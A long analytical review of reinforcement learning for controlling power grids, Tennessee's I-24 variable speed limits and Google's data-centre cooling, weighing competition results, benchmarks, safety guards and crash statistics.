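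These counts all cover a single action. Relieving an overload can take two or three actions, as on the Dutch network described earlier. With 66,810 options at each step, there are about 4.5 billion possible two-action sequences.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

The French grid operator RTE launched these competitions in 2019 to interest machine-learning researchers in the problem. Since 2020 they have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator, which advances in five-minute steps. At each step the agent (the program that controls the grid) receives the line loadings, generation, demand and current topology. By default, it can reconfigure one substation and switch one line, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. The simulator handles voltage and balances generation and demand.

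If a line stays above its limit for three steps, the simulator disconnects it for at least ten steps. The episode ends in failure as soon as any generator or load loses its connection to the grid. Otherwise it runs to the end of the scenario, often a week or a month.

In the scoring system introduced in 2020, an immediate blackout scores −100 and an agent that does nothing scores 0. Completing every scenario earns 80, and the last 20 points are for reducing operating costs such as energy losses. An agent that scores 50 therefore does much better than one that does nothing, but still fails to prevent a blackout in some scenarios.

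The contests became harder over time. The first used a 14-substation grid. The 2020 contests used grids of 36 and 118 substations, with planned maintenance. In one track, an "opponent" also disconnected lines without warning. In 2021 agents could also raise an alarm, and they earned points for doing so in good time before a failure. A limit on alarms discouraged constant warnings. The 2022 contest added batteries and a larger share of wind and solar power.

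Most winning entries combined a trained network with a good deal of conventional programming. In a typical entry, each five-minute decision works roughly like this:

1. If every line is below a threshold, often about 95% of its limit, the program leaves the grid alone, apart from reconnecting lines and returning substations to their normal layout.
2. If a line is above the threshold, a neural network ranks a shortlist of switching actions. The designers have usually cut this list in advance from tens of thousands to a few hundred or a couple of thousand.
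3. The simulator tests the top-ranked actions one step ahead, using a forecast.
4. The program carries out the action that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest loading. In later contests it could also call on a redispatch optimiser.

Reinforcement learning affects only the ranking in the second step. The winner of both 2020 tracks worked this way, with an expanded set of actions. The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, used a version of AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search several moves ahead.

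According to van der Sar and colleagues, the second- and third-placed entries in the 2022 competition used no learning. The runner-up tested a shortlist of 314 switching actions by brute force and added a redispatch optimiser. Its designers had tried learned agents, but these did no better. The third-placed team drew 1,000 line-switching actions at random, combined them with redispatch, and at each step chose the one that most reduced the heaviest loading.

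### How much of the success is due to learning

Lehna and colleagues studied this question using a Huawei team's entry that had come second in a 2020 competition track. The team simulated all 66,918 topology actions whenever a line was close to its limit, and kept the 208 that most often worked best. A rule-based agent then tested those 208 at each dangerous moment and took the best one. The team trained a neural network to imitate this agent, then trained it further with PPO.

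Lehna and colleagues improved the rule-based agent in two ways. First, they added 300 actions found by a search that simulates each action together with the loss of each line on a list and selects the action with the mildest worst case. Second, they had the agent restore the normal layout whenever all lines were below 80%. Over 30 random seeds, the average score rose from 38.4 to 41.9 with the first change and to 48.9 with both. A learned agent with the same improvements scored 49.1, a difference that was far from statistically significant.

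The learned agent was faster, however, and it switched less erratically in one July week that Lehna and colleagues examined. But most of the improvement in score came from a better list of actions and a simple rule about when to undo them. The learned agent also relied on hand-written rules and had started by imitating the rule-based agent, so the experiment measures what a learned ranking adds to an otherwise similar program.

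The 2025 survey by van der Sar and colleagues includes a test on the 14-substation grid. A "greedy" agent, which simulates every action one step ahead and takes the best, completed all the episodes. PPO completed 78.6%, or 94.0% after they combined the best settings from a long series of experiments. When an opponent attacked the lines, no agent completed an episode. The greedy agent then survived 9.0% of the time steps and the best-tuned PPO agent 8.6%. (The attacks may have been too severe to be informative, since other researchers found that losing some of these lines makes the grid almost impossible to operate.)

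Learning has the least to offer on this grid because there are few actions to search. The greedy agent took about 370 milliseconds to test 133 actions, compared with 2 milliseconds for PPO, but neither delay matters when decisions are five minutes apart. At the same speed per action, searching 66,810 actions one step ahead would take about three minutes, and a full search two steps ahead would take almost five months. A learned ranking can make such a search practical by discarding most of the options. The survey describes several agents from 2024 and 2025 that do this without reinforcement learning. They learned only by imitating a greedy expert, and outperformed it with less computation.

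The other obvious alternative to a learned agent is optimisation software. Fuxjäger and colleagues, who built the winning 2022 entry, report that their learned topology agent combined with a redispatch optimiser survived 82% of the time on the competition grid, compared with 75% for the optimiser alone, and had 60% lower redispatch costs. They also planned 246 separate days on which congestion would occur, this time without attacks. Switching alone left 5.2% of the original congestion. Redispatch alone left 0.68%, while an even mix of the two left 0.39% and used about a fifth as much redispatch.

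This is good evidence that switching is valuable and that a learned agent can find useful switching actions on a 118-substation grid. It is weaker evidence for learning itself, because the optimiser used for comparison couldn't take switching actions. A fairer comparison would be an optimiser combined with a brute-force search over switching actions. The second-place entry in the same competition used roughly this approach.

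Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested how their switching plans held up when the forecast was wrong, changing wind output by 10% across the grid or by 25% in opposite directions in the east and west. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small number made it far worse than doing nothing, with overloads they call "potentially disastrous". Those few cases matter more to an operator than the average, and are a reason to test each plan against several forecasts before using it.

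### Standard benchmarks

Competition entries use different shortlists, inputs and rules, so differences in their scores can't be attributed to the learning algorithm alone. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a benchmark of 39 standard tasks, built on Grid2Op and designed with grid operators. The reward combines a bonus for each step survived, a term for spare capacity on the lines, and a penalty for energy losses and redispatch costs. The main measure is the survival rate, the average fraction of a simulated month for which the grid keeps running.

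They tested general-purpose algorithms, with and without two simple rules. The "idle" rule does nothing while all lines are below 95% of their limits. The "recovery" rule uses such quiet periods to restore the original topology. These are the survival rates for PPO at the easiest level, where the agent has only 50 switching actions, preselected by simulation:

| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
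|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, maintenance and attacks | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, attacks and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The idle rule helped DQN even more, raising its survival rate on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86. Telling an agent when to do nothing mattered more there than the choice of algorithm. On the larger grids, no combination of algorithm and rules exceeded 0.29, or about eight days of a 28-day episode. Agents that learned redispatch without the rules reached at most 0.25 on any grid. A version trained under explicit safety constraints performed poorly even with 14 substations.

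These figures are a starting point for other researchers and may understate what learning can do, because each training run was limited to 48 hours on ordinary processors and none of the agents had the search and simulation that the competition winners used. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.29 shows that success on the 14-substation grid proves little about a national grid, which may have thousands of buses (electrical connection points).

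Real grids also have several control areas. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, divides each grid among agents that control separate zones and observe mainly their own. The best-performing method for switching was MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. Its agents act separately, but during training they share a critic that takes the whole grid's state as input.

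On the 14-substation grid, three MAPPO agents had a survival rate of 0.79 over two years of test data, compared with 0.38 for a single PPO agent that observed the whole grid and 0.18 for doing nothing. The idle rule, which was very helpful in RL2Grid, reduced the agents' survival rate to about 0.2. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the rule left the agents too few chances to learn to coordinate.

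On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO's switching failed within a few steps. Doing nothing on this grid gave a survival rate of 0.29 in the redispatch tests, so the learned switching probably did harm. According to the paper, MAPPO failed because good sequences are very rare among so many actions, relieving a line in one zone can overload a distant one, and early mistakes often can't be undone.

Redispatch was much easier to learn, because it needs only one adjustable number per generator or battery. On the same large grid, MAPPO scored 0.58 and a single PPO agent 0.67, compared with 0.34 for a rule that only reconnects lines. Both learned methods did clearly better than taking no action, but the simulated grid still failed during many weeks.

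### Voltage control on a model of New England's grid

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, used the most realistic model in this group, a production-grade model from ISO New England, which operates the transmission grid in six US states. Despite the paper's title, all the tests were simulations. The full model has about 21,000 buses and 19,000 circuit breakers. Merging buses separated only by breakers reduced it to about 1,200 buses and 3,400 branches (mostly lines and transformers).

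Engineers express voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the design value, so 0.95 to 1.05 on a 345-kilovolt line means roughly 328 to 362 kilovolts. The basic reward for each control action is

$$r = \begin{cases} +R_p & \text{if every voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05} \\ -R_n & \text{if any is outside that band but all are between 0.8 and 1.2} \\ \text{a large penalty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

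An episode's score is the average over its actions, so an agent does best by correcting every voltage at the first attempt.

Operators worry that their models contain errors, so Shi and colleagues trained agents on models with deliberate errors and tested them on the correct ones. In different runs, they changed the impedance of one line by 8% or 20%, or of every line by a random amount of up to 20% in either direction. In the two-line example above, raising the first line's impedance by 20% would reduce its flow from 200 MW to about 188. The agents still corrected voltages almost as well as those trained on exact models, usually with a single action. The errors had more effect when the agents also had to minimise energy losses, probably because many settings keep the voltage within an acceptable band but few minimise losses.

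This result is encouraging for the simulation-to-reality gap, but it comes from test systems with 14 and 200 buses, and Shi and colleagues didn't repeat it on the New England model. They also tested only errors in impedances, while a model of a real grid can also have the wrong position for a switch or the wrong response for a generator.

The tests on the 200-bus system also addressed wear on equipment. Without an incentive to limit its actions, an agent changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 cases. A bonus for each transformer left alone reduced the number of adjustments, and voltages still stayed within limits.

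Shi and colleagues trained an SAC agent for the New England model on 20 selected outages, some with one component out of service (N-1) and some with two (N-2). They then tested it in 5,000 scenarios covering ten outages it had not seen in training. It corrected the voltages in one step every time, which matters because needing several attempts would expose equipment to bad voltages for longer. The agent seems to have learned something more general about the grid, because one that had only memorised a response to each training outage would probably have failed some of these tests.

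The test may have been easier than it sounds, because in the earlier trials on the 20 outages, a top score of 500 meant that the loss of the line had removed the voltage problem before the agent acted. Shi and colleagues also compared the learned agents only with each other, so the results don't show how often a conventional voltage controller would have succeeded.

The larger problem is that the tests cover few of the possible outages. N-1 security has to hold for every component, and 3,400 branches give about 3,400 single outages, before counting generators, and nearly 5.8 million pairs. The 5,000 scenarios vary demand and generation a great deal but include only ten types of outage. Shi and colleagues chose those ten for variety and difficulty, which makes the result more impressive but gives no way to calculate a failure rate for the rest. Even if the ten had been a random sample, a perfect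 record would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on as many as 26% of all outages.

N-1 security also covers line loadings, which this reward does not measure. A setting that corrects every voltage could in principle leave a line overloaded after the next fault. Grid2Op studies test N-1 security only partly, too. The opponent in the 2020 contest attacked only ten lines, and Marchesini and colleagues list exhaustive N-1 testing among the features that *RL2Grid* lacks.

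An operator could use the control room's existing "what-if" studies to test a learned agent's proposed action against thousands of faults before taking it. Showing that the agent always proposes an action that passes is much harder, because the test would have to cover every state the grid might be in.

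## Learned speed limits on a Nashville highway and other road trials

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained in simulation began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 (I-24) between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. It runs 67 controllers, one for each overhead gantry, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, day and night, each controller chooses the limit shown on its gantry. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, this was the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for variable speed limits. The system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months and was still running when they published.

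The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning. The signs are there mainly to warn drivers to slow down before they reach stopped traffic. As drivers approach the back of a queue, the limits on successive gantries, about half a mile apart, drop from 60 to 50, 40 and then 30 mph.

Tennessee's transport department switched on the variable speed limit signs on 20 June 2023. A rule-based algorithm set limits close to the measured traffic speed for almost nine months before the learned policy came into use. Most of the published crash figures compare the road before and after June 2023, so they measure the effect of having variable speed limits at all.

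### How each controller chooses a speed

Every gantry is a separate agent, but all the agents share one neural network. Each agent receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed at a radar sensor just past its gantry
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the speed and the occupancy at the sensor belonging to the next gantry upstream
- the limit that the next gantry downstream intends to show.

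Each agent picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for its sign. No agent observes the whole road, but they choose in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each has the limit that drivers will see after passing its sign.

At each step, an agent's reward is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{adaptability}} + w_2 R_{\text{safety}} + w_3 R_{\text{mobility}}$$

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly ahead of a queue, and the mobility term rewards a high limit when the road is clear. No term measures crashes, so any safety benefit depends on whether smooth, timely warnings prevent them.

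Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, on a simulated seven-mile stretch of the westbound road. The simulation had eight agents spaced half a mile apart upstream of a busy on-ramp. In the first hour of each two-hour run, 1,850 vehicles per lane entered the main road, enough to create a queue. In the second hour, the flow halved and the queue cleared. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, but they also slowed the drivers behind them. Because the agents share one neural network and use only local measurements, the team could copy the policy to 34 gantries in a simulation of the full 17 miles, and later to the real road.

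From January 2024 until the launch, the policy ran in open loop, receiving live sensor data without controlling the signs. This was useful because real conditions didn't match the simulator. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared samples of what the agents observed in simulation and at rush hour on I-24. The simulated samples differed more from the real ones than the real ones differed from day to day. The sensors had also changed, from one reading a minute in training to one every 30 seconds.

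The deployed speed-limit policy is frozen, so it does not learn online from traffic. Zhang and colleagues took the trained policy out of the simulator, put rules around it and deployed it, and engineers refined the algorithm in some later software releases. Castro and Barbour (2025) write in the state's final report on the project, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, that the wider software system "is now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs", but neither paper by Zhang and colleagues describes any such learning by the speed-limit policy.

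### The mask and the three guards

The policy's choice passes through four checks before drivers see it. The first, action masking, enforces a US traffic sign rule that the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. If the next gantry downstream is due to show 40, the software removes 60 and 70 from the list before the policy chooses. The reward encourages small steps but can't guarantee them.

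Three safety guards can then change the result:

- Speed matching keeps the limit close to the real traffic speed. If the policy picks 30, the guard replaces it with the next multiple of 10 above the measured speed, without exceeding the downstream limit by more than 10. It makes a similar correction when the policy picks 70 on a crowded road. It leaves choices of 40, 50 and 60 alone.
- The maximum-limit guard lowers any choice that exceeds the legal maximum for that stretch.
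- The "debounce" guard removes isolated peaks, where one sign shows a higher limit than the signs on both sides of it. It lowers the peak to the higher of its two neighbours.

In an invented example, a driver passes six signs, A to F, with one queue near C and another near F. The software starts at F and works backwards.

| Sign | Traffic speed (mph) | Allowed by the mask | Policy's choice | After speed matching | Shown to drivers |
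|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | up to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 45 | up to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 27 | up to 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 46 | up to 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 43 | up to 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| F | 24 | any | 30 | 30 | 30 |

At E, the policy picks 30 although traffic is moving at 43 mph. Matching the speed alone would give 50, but F shows 30, so the guard stops at 40. At D, the policy picks 50, which is a reasonable limit for that spot. But a driver would then see 30, 50 and 40 in succession, an invitation to accelerate for half a mile and brake again. The debounce guard lowers D to 40. (The 2024 paper has the guard use the lower neighbour instead. Here that would set D to 30 and turn E into a new isolated peak.)

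The speed-matching rule restricts what learning can achieve on this road. The traffic management centre required it so that staff could easily explain the speed limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule excludes more unusual strategies, such as slowing traffic well upstream to dissolve a wave of congestion. Such a strategy worked in the Netherlands, where engineers tested a conventional algorithm called SPECIALIST, based on the theory of shock waves in traffic, on 14 kilometres of the A12 motorway. When activated, it resolved nearly 80% of the waves. The I-24 controller has a more modest job, mostly deciding how early and how gradually to warn drivers.

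### What the 98% figure counts

The headline of the deployment is that the policy acts without intervention from the guards up to 98% of the time. That figure leaves out the gantries where the legal maximum is below 70 mph. The shares of decisions that reached the road unaltered between March and September 2024 are:

| | All gantries | Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
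| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

There is a good reason for the exclusion. Training assumed that every agent had the same five speeds available, so an agent on a 55 mph stretch picks 70 whenever the road is clear, and the guard lowers it every time. This accounts for 16% of all westbound decisions and says little about how the policy handles traffic. (Zhang and colleagues put the number of these gantries at ten in 2024 and twelve in 2025.)

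The peak-hour figures are more informative, because a high all-day average is easy to achieve when the road is clear for most of the day and 70 mph is the obvious choice. During the eastbound rush, the guards changed about one decision in seven, even on the ordinary stretches, nearly always because the policy's limit was too far from the traffic speed. Decisions are also listed as unaltered in the table if the mask had already removed the option the policy preferred, so the table understates how much the hand-written rules contribute.

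Even if the 98% figure is accurate, it means only that the policy rarely breaks the operators' rules. A simple program that always displayed the measured speed, rounded up and limited to steps of 10 mph, would also need few corrections. Testing whether learning helps drivers requires comparing the policy with another controller.

### Learned and rule-based control on the same traffic

Zhang and colleagues made two such comparisons, the first of which measured missed and false warnings. On about four miles of the road, 276 high-definition cameras track individual vehicles, and the team used the camera data to reconstruct what a driver in each lane would have encountered. They counted a missed warning if a sign showed more than 30 mph and a vehicle passing it would have slowed to below 30 before the next gantry. They counted a false warning if a sign showed 30 but traffic stayed above 40 until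 the next gantry.

The data came from seven westbound gantries on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned policy controlled the signs while the rule-based algorithm ran alongside it in open loop. The learned policy gave the right warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the rules, and false warnings were about equally rare (1.6% and 1.7%). The paper calls this a 14% improvement. The learned policy missed less than half as many warnings as the rules did (11.4% compared with 25.6%).

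This is the best evidence that the learned policy improved on its predecessor, because both algorithms were compared on the same traffic at the same moments. The main weakness is that seven gantries in one month's morning rush hours may not represent the other 60. The traffic had also already responded to the learned policy's signs, which could bias the comparison slightly towards either algorithm.

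The same test showed that the policy's accuracy depends heavily on its sensors. When the team judged the policy by the roadside radar data that it also used as input, it appeared to give 98.0% of warnings correctly, but its true score, based on camera data, was 88.6%. When they used the camera data as input instead, the true score rose to 94.0%. Better measurements would therefore prevent almost half of the missed warnings without any change to the policy.

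The second comparison measured the response to unexpected congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. The team searched radar records from January to June 2024 by hand and found 546 such events. On average the learned policy lowered a limit within a minute of the start, while the rule-based algorithm typically took 2.15 minutes. The reported 75% reduction in response time implies a saving of about 1.6 minutes, during which some 90 vehicles pass an average point on the road in one direction. The traffic centre's log recorded events more than nine minutes after they began. Some staff now check the cameras for a crash when the speed limits drop unexpectedly.

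Some of this gain may come from settings rather than learning. Staff told Castro and Barbour's team in interviews that the new software had allowed the activation threshold to fall from three minutes to 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with the latest version of the rules, but they don't show how fast a rule-based algorithm tuned for speed could be.

### Three evaluations of the crash record

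The public and other cities will mostly want to know whether crashes fell. Besides the paper by Zhang and colleagues and the state's final report, there is a separate state-funded study from the University of Tennessee, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025). Their results look contradictory because they measured different things.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Castro and Barbour | Gu and Han |
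|---|---|---|---|
| Period before | June 2022 – June 2023 | January 2021 – June 2023 | July 2021 – June 2023 |
| Period after | June 2023 – June 2024 | June 2023 – December 2024 | July 2023 – June 2025 |
| Headline fall in crashes | 26% | 14%, when signs were active | 18.1%, suspected serious injuries only |
| Broader crash measure | 42.0 a month before, 42.3 after | 7% fewer primary crashes a year | 6.6% fewer non-fatal crashes than predicted |
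| Travel time | not evaluated | little change on weekdays | peak westbound trips much slower |
| Benefit-cost ratio | none | 4.98 | 1.13 |

Zhang and colleagues give the 26% figure in their abstract and call it preliminary, but they don't show how they derived it. They count a sign as active whenever it shows less than the maximum speed limit. Crashes near active signs fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month (14%), while crashes near inactive signs rose from 23.6 to 26.5 (12%). The 26% looks like the sum of these two changes, on the assumption that crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12% if there had been no signs. That assumption is possible, but the correct calculation then gives 24%, and total crashes on the road barely changed.

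The state's 14% fall is the first half of the same result, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also amounts to only about 31 crashes in a year, and if crashes happen independently at a steady rate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Secondary crashes, those that follow from an earlier one, halved from about 86 to 43 a year, which is much too large a fall for chance to be a likely explanation. Gu and Han, who used a different definition of secondary crashes, found a smaller decline, from 213 in two years to 174.

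Deciding which crashes belong in the "active" group is also difficult. There were no signs in the year before June 2023, so Zhang and colleagues ran the old radar data through the algorithm to work out when signs would have been active. Gu and Han checked the old detectors against data from vehicles on the road and found that the detectors' speed readings were often far too high or too low, especially near the two ends of the corridor. The state only began replacing the detectors in March 2023. Such errors would put some of the earlier crashes in the wrong group.

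Gu and Han's approach is the most careful in principle. I-24 got its signs partly because it had one of the worst crash records in Tennessee, and crashes often fall on a road chosen after some bad years even if nothing is changed. They therefore used crash data from I-40 and I-65 near Nashville in a statistical model that predicts what would have happened on I-24 without the signs. The model predicted 29.3 suspected serious-injury crashes, and they report 5.3 fewer, which is the 18.1% reduction. But their table gives the actual number as 34, which would be an increase of 16%. The 18.1% figure is correct only if the actual number was 24, and even then the difference is only about five crashes.

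The larger categories are more reliable. Crashes with suspected minor injuries were 10.4% below the prediction, those with possible injuries 17.5% below, and those with only property damage 3.8% below. Non-fatal crashes as a whole were 6.6% below. Rear-end crashes, the kind that warnings should prevent, were 14.0% below. There were too few deaths to support any conclusion, with seven after the signs went live and a prediction of about three. The percentages are best treated as approximate because the study's crash totals don't match. One set rises from 2,970 in the two years before to 3,046 in the two years after, while the totals used in the model fall from 2,750 to about 2,330.

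Crash databases are also incomplete. According to Castro and Barbour, the traffic centre's database contained 56% of the crashes that the I-24 cameras detected over about five months, and the police-based database contained 45%. The traffic centre also became somewhat better at noticing crashes after the new system arrived, which would make the later period look worse than it was.

Official summaries have made these figures sound stronger. The headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the system but omits the condition that signs were active. The department's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) gives 18.1% as the decline in total crashes, although Gu and Han report it only for suspected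 serious injuries.

### Why the crash figures don't measure learning

None of these headline figures measures the effect of the learned policy alone. Zhang and colleagues studied the year after June 2023, and the learned policy controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of it. They pooled the two algorithms' results to get a larger sample. Gu and Han evaluated the signs as a whole and wrote that the AI-based software was outside their study. They dated its deployment to late summer 2025, about a year and a half later than the other two accounts.

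Castro and Barbour did divide the period into phases and compare each with the same months in earlier years:

| Phase | Primary crashes before | Primary crashes after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs live, June to September 2023 | 448 | 369 | −18% |
| Rule-based decision software, September 2023 to February 2024 | 827 | 822 | −1% |
| Learned policy, March to December 2024 | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% |

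Results vary so much between phases that one can't tell how much of the 15-point improvement from the second row to the third came from the change of algorithm. The first phase, which had no learned policy, shows the largest fall of all, and the State of Tennessee (2023) reported an even larger one, 25%, for the first two months. The phases also cover different seasons, and by 2024 drivers had had longer to get used to the signs.

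The severity figures don't show an advantage for the learned phase either. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30, deaths fell from 9 to 8, and the estimated cost of crashes rose by 14%. Castro and Barbour attribute the higher cost mainly to the serious injuries. But at the costs they assign to injuries and deaths, three more serious injuries and one fewer death would reduce the total by about $9 million, so something else must explain the increase.

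Castro and Barbour explain that the state was unwilling to turn the signs off for a comparison, because drivers would lose any benefit. Operators could still run a better experiment by alternating between the learned policy and the rules from week to week for a year or two, with the signs working throughout. It is reasonable to believe that the learned policy warns drivers better, but whether it prevents more crashes will remain unknown until someone runs such a test.

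### Travel time and value for money

The two evaluations of travel time disagree mainly because they measured different hours. Castro and Barbour used weekday averages of around 23 minutes for the corridor and found relatively little change, with 8% more traffic. Gu and Han looked only at peak hours. Their average westbound times, for years that run from July to June, were:

| Year | Westbound peak travel time (minutes) |
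|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 26.1 |
| 2022–23 | 29.7 |
| 2023–24, first year with signs | 32.5 |
| 2024–25 | 31.4 |

The often-quoted increase from 26 to 32.5 minutes therefore includes 3.6 minutes from before the signs went live. The peak average rose another 2.8 minutes the next year, then fell by about one minute the year after. Eastbound, it rose only from 23.9 to 25.3 minutes over the whole period. Gu and Han conclude that the signs helped to slow an existing trend. They may be right, but traffic growth and recovery from the pandemic could also have changed the trend.

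There are signs that the speed-limit system has made trips slower. In both directions, peak congestion now begins 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which Gu and Han think is probably due to the system's cautious settings. In Castro and Barbour's own figures for the learned phase, average westbound trips took 7% longer than in the same months of 2021 and 2022. Slowing drivers before they reach a queue may be worth an extra minute or two per trip if it prevents crashes, but the system shouldn't be promoted as a solution to congestion.

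The benefit-cost ratios differ more than the underlying evidence does. Castro and Barbour get 4.98 by assuming that the equipment lasts 15 years and discounting future benefits at 3.1% a year. Gu and Han get 1.13 using 10 years and 7%. With Gu and Han's lifespan and discount rate, Castro and Barbour's ratio falls to about 2.7. Most of the remaining gap comes from the value of prevented crashes, which Castro and Barbour put at $29.8 million a year and Gu and Han at $10.7 million. Castro and Barbour include deaths, at $13.2 million each, although the corridor has fewer than ten a year and a difference of one or two could easily be chance. Gu and Han leave deaths out and assign lower values to suspected serious and minor injuries, but a higher value to possible injuries.

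Neither ratio is a reliable guide. Gu and Han count no savings from shorter delays because delays grew, but they don't subtract the cost of the extra delay either. They estimate that delay cost drivers about $6.5 million more in the first year with signs than the average of the two years before. Much of that increase would have happened anyway, so charging all of it to the project would be unfair, but doing so would bring the ratio below 0.5, which shows how sensitive the result is. Both ratios also include tens of millions of dollars for gantries, sensors and other roadside equipment. The learned policy is a small part of the cost, so a city that already has such signs would need a different calculation to decide whether to change the software.

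All of these effects depend on drivers. Gu and Han found the lowest compliance in the left lane and among morning commuters heading into Nashville, and recommend enforcement during congested periods. (Their measure can't distinguish a driver who obeys a 30 mph limit from one stuck in a queue, so real compliance is probably lower than it appears.)

### Other road trials

Virginia's variable speed limits, by contrast, don't appear to use machine learning. The state activated signs on 15 miles of northbound Interstate 95 in June 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026), the algorithm identifies the state of the traffic from detector readings, recommends a speed between 35 and 70 mph for each site, and then smooths the speeds so that they don't change abruptly over time or from sign to sign. Like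 the Nashville system, it is designed to anticipate congestion and was developed in a traffic simulator, but its designers refined the procedure themselves instead of having a program learn it from a reward.

In the first eight months, the rate of fatal and injury crashes was 22% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and the rate of rear-end crashes was 9% lower. The first drop is larger than Gu and Han's estimates for injury crashes in Nashville, and the second is smaller than their 14.0% for rear-end crashes. The results show that injury crashes can fall substantially after variable speed limits are introduced, even without learning. A Belgian evaluation that Zhang and colleagues cite similarly found 18% fewer injury crashes. The comparison with Nashville doesn't show which algorithm is better, because the roads, drivers and counting methods differ.

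Virginia's figures are also early. An earlier federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System on I-95 in Virginia* (2024), reported a 13% reduction in fatal and serious crashes. The state's own evaluation, *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System*, calls one of its values "very preliminary" and recommends a new assessment once three years of data are available.

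An earlier experiment on I-24 also used reinforcement learning. In November 2022, researchers put learned controllers in 100 vehicles and drove them in ordinary traffic near Nashville to test whether a small number of steadily driven cars could smooth out stop-and-go waves. Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it as the largest field test of automated vehicles for this purpose. The policy influenced the speed of the equipped cars directly, so it didn't need other drivers to obey a sign. But it needed those cars to be on the road whenever congestion formed, whereas a gantry sign reaches everyone who drives under it. The test was also temporary and used a research fleet, while the speed-limit controllers went into round-the-clock service.

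## Learned control of cooling plants and grid voltage in live operation

The speed-limit policy on I-24 did not learn from the traffic it controlled. Cooling plants provide the clearest public record of engineers retraining a controller on new data while it ran the equipment. Cooling suits this kind of experiment because meters show a decision's effect on energy use within minutes, temperatures usually change slowly enough for someone to step in, and the old control rules can still take over.

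### Google's data-centre controller

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who checked and applied them. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that this result later drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. The operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and asked whether the system could do it on its own. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Gamble and Gao announced a version that controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

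Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings. The software chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfied its safety limits, and sent it to the data centre. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates how certain it is about each action and discards those with low confidence.
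- Two layers verify each chosen action: the cloud software checks it against limits set by the operators, and the local control system checks it against its own.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
- The system continuously monitors whether the AI is breaking any safety limit.
- If it is, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- That switch is smooth, so the equipment doesn't receive sudden changes.
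- The ordinary control rules serve as a backup whenever the plant leaves AI control.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Only the uncertainty estimate relies on the neural networks to predict their own errors correctly. The other seven safeguards would work with almost any controller, learned or not. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the plant could physically use, giving up some savings for reliability.

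The savings in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Over roughly the same period, the number of training examples rose from about 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data, which is plausible, but they compared each result with the plant's performance before AI control, and other things changed in those months. Some of the rise could have come from the arrival of winter, because their graph starts in September 2017 and one operator was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. They also did not run a frozen copy of the early controller for comparison, so the effect of the later training can't be separated from that of other changes.

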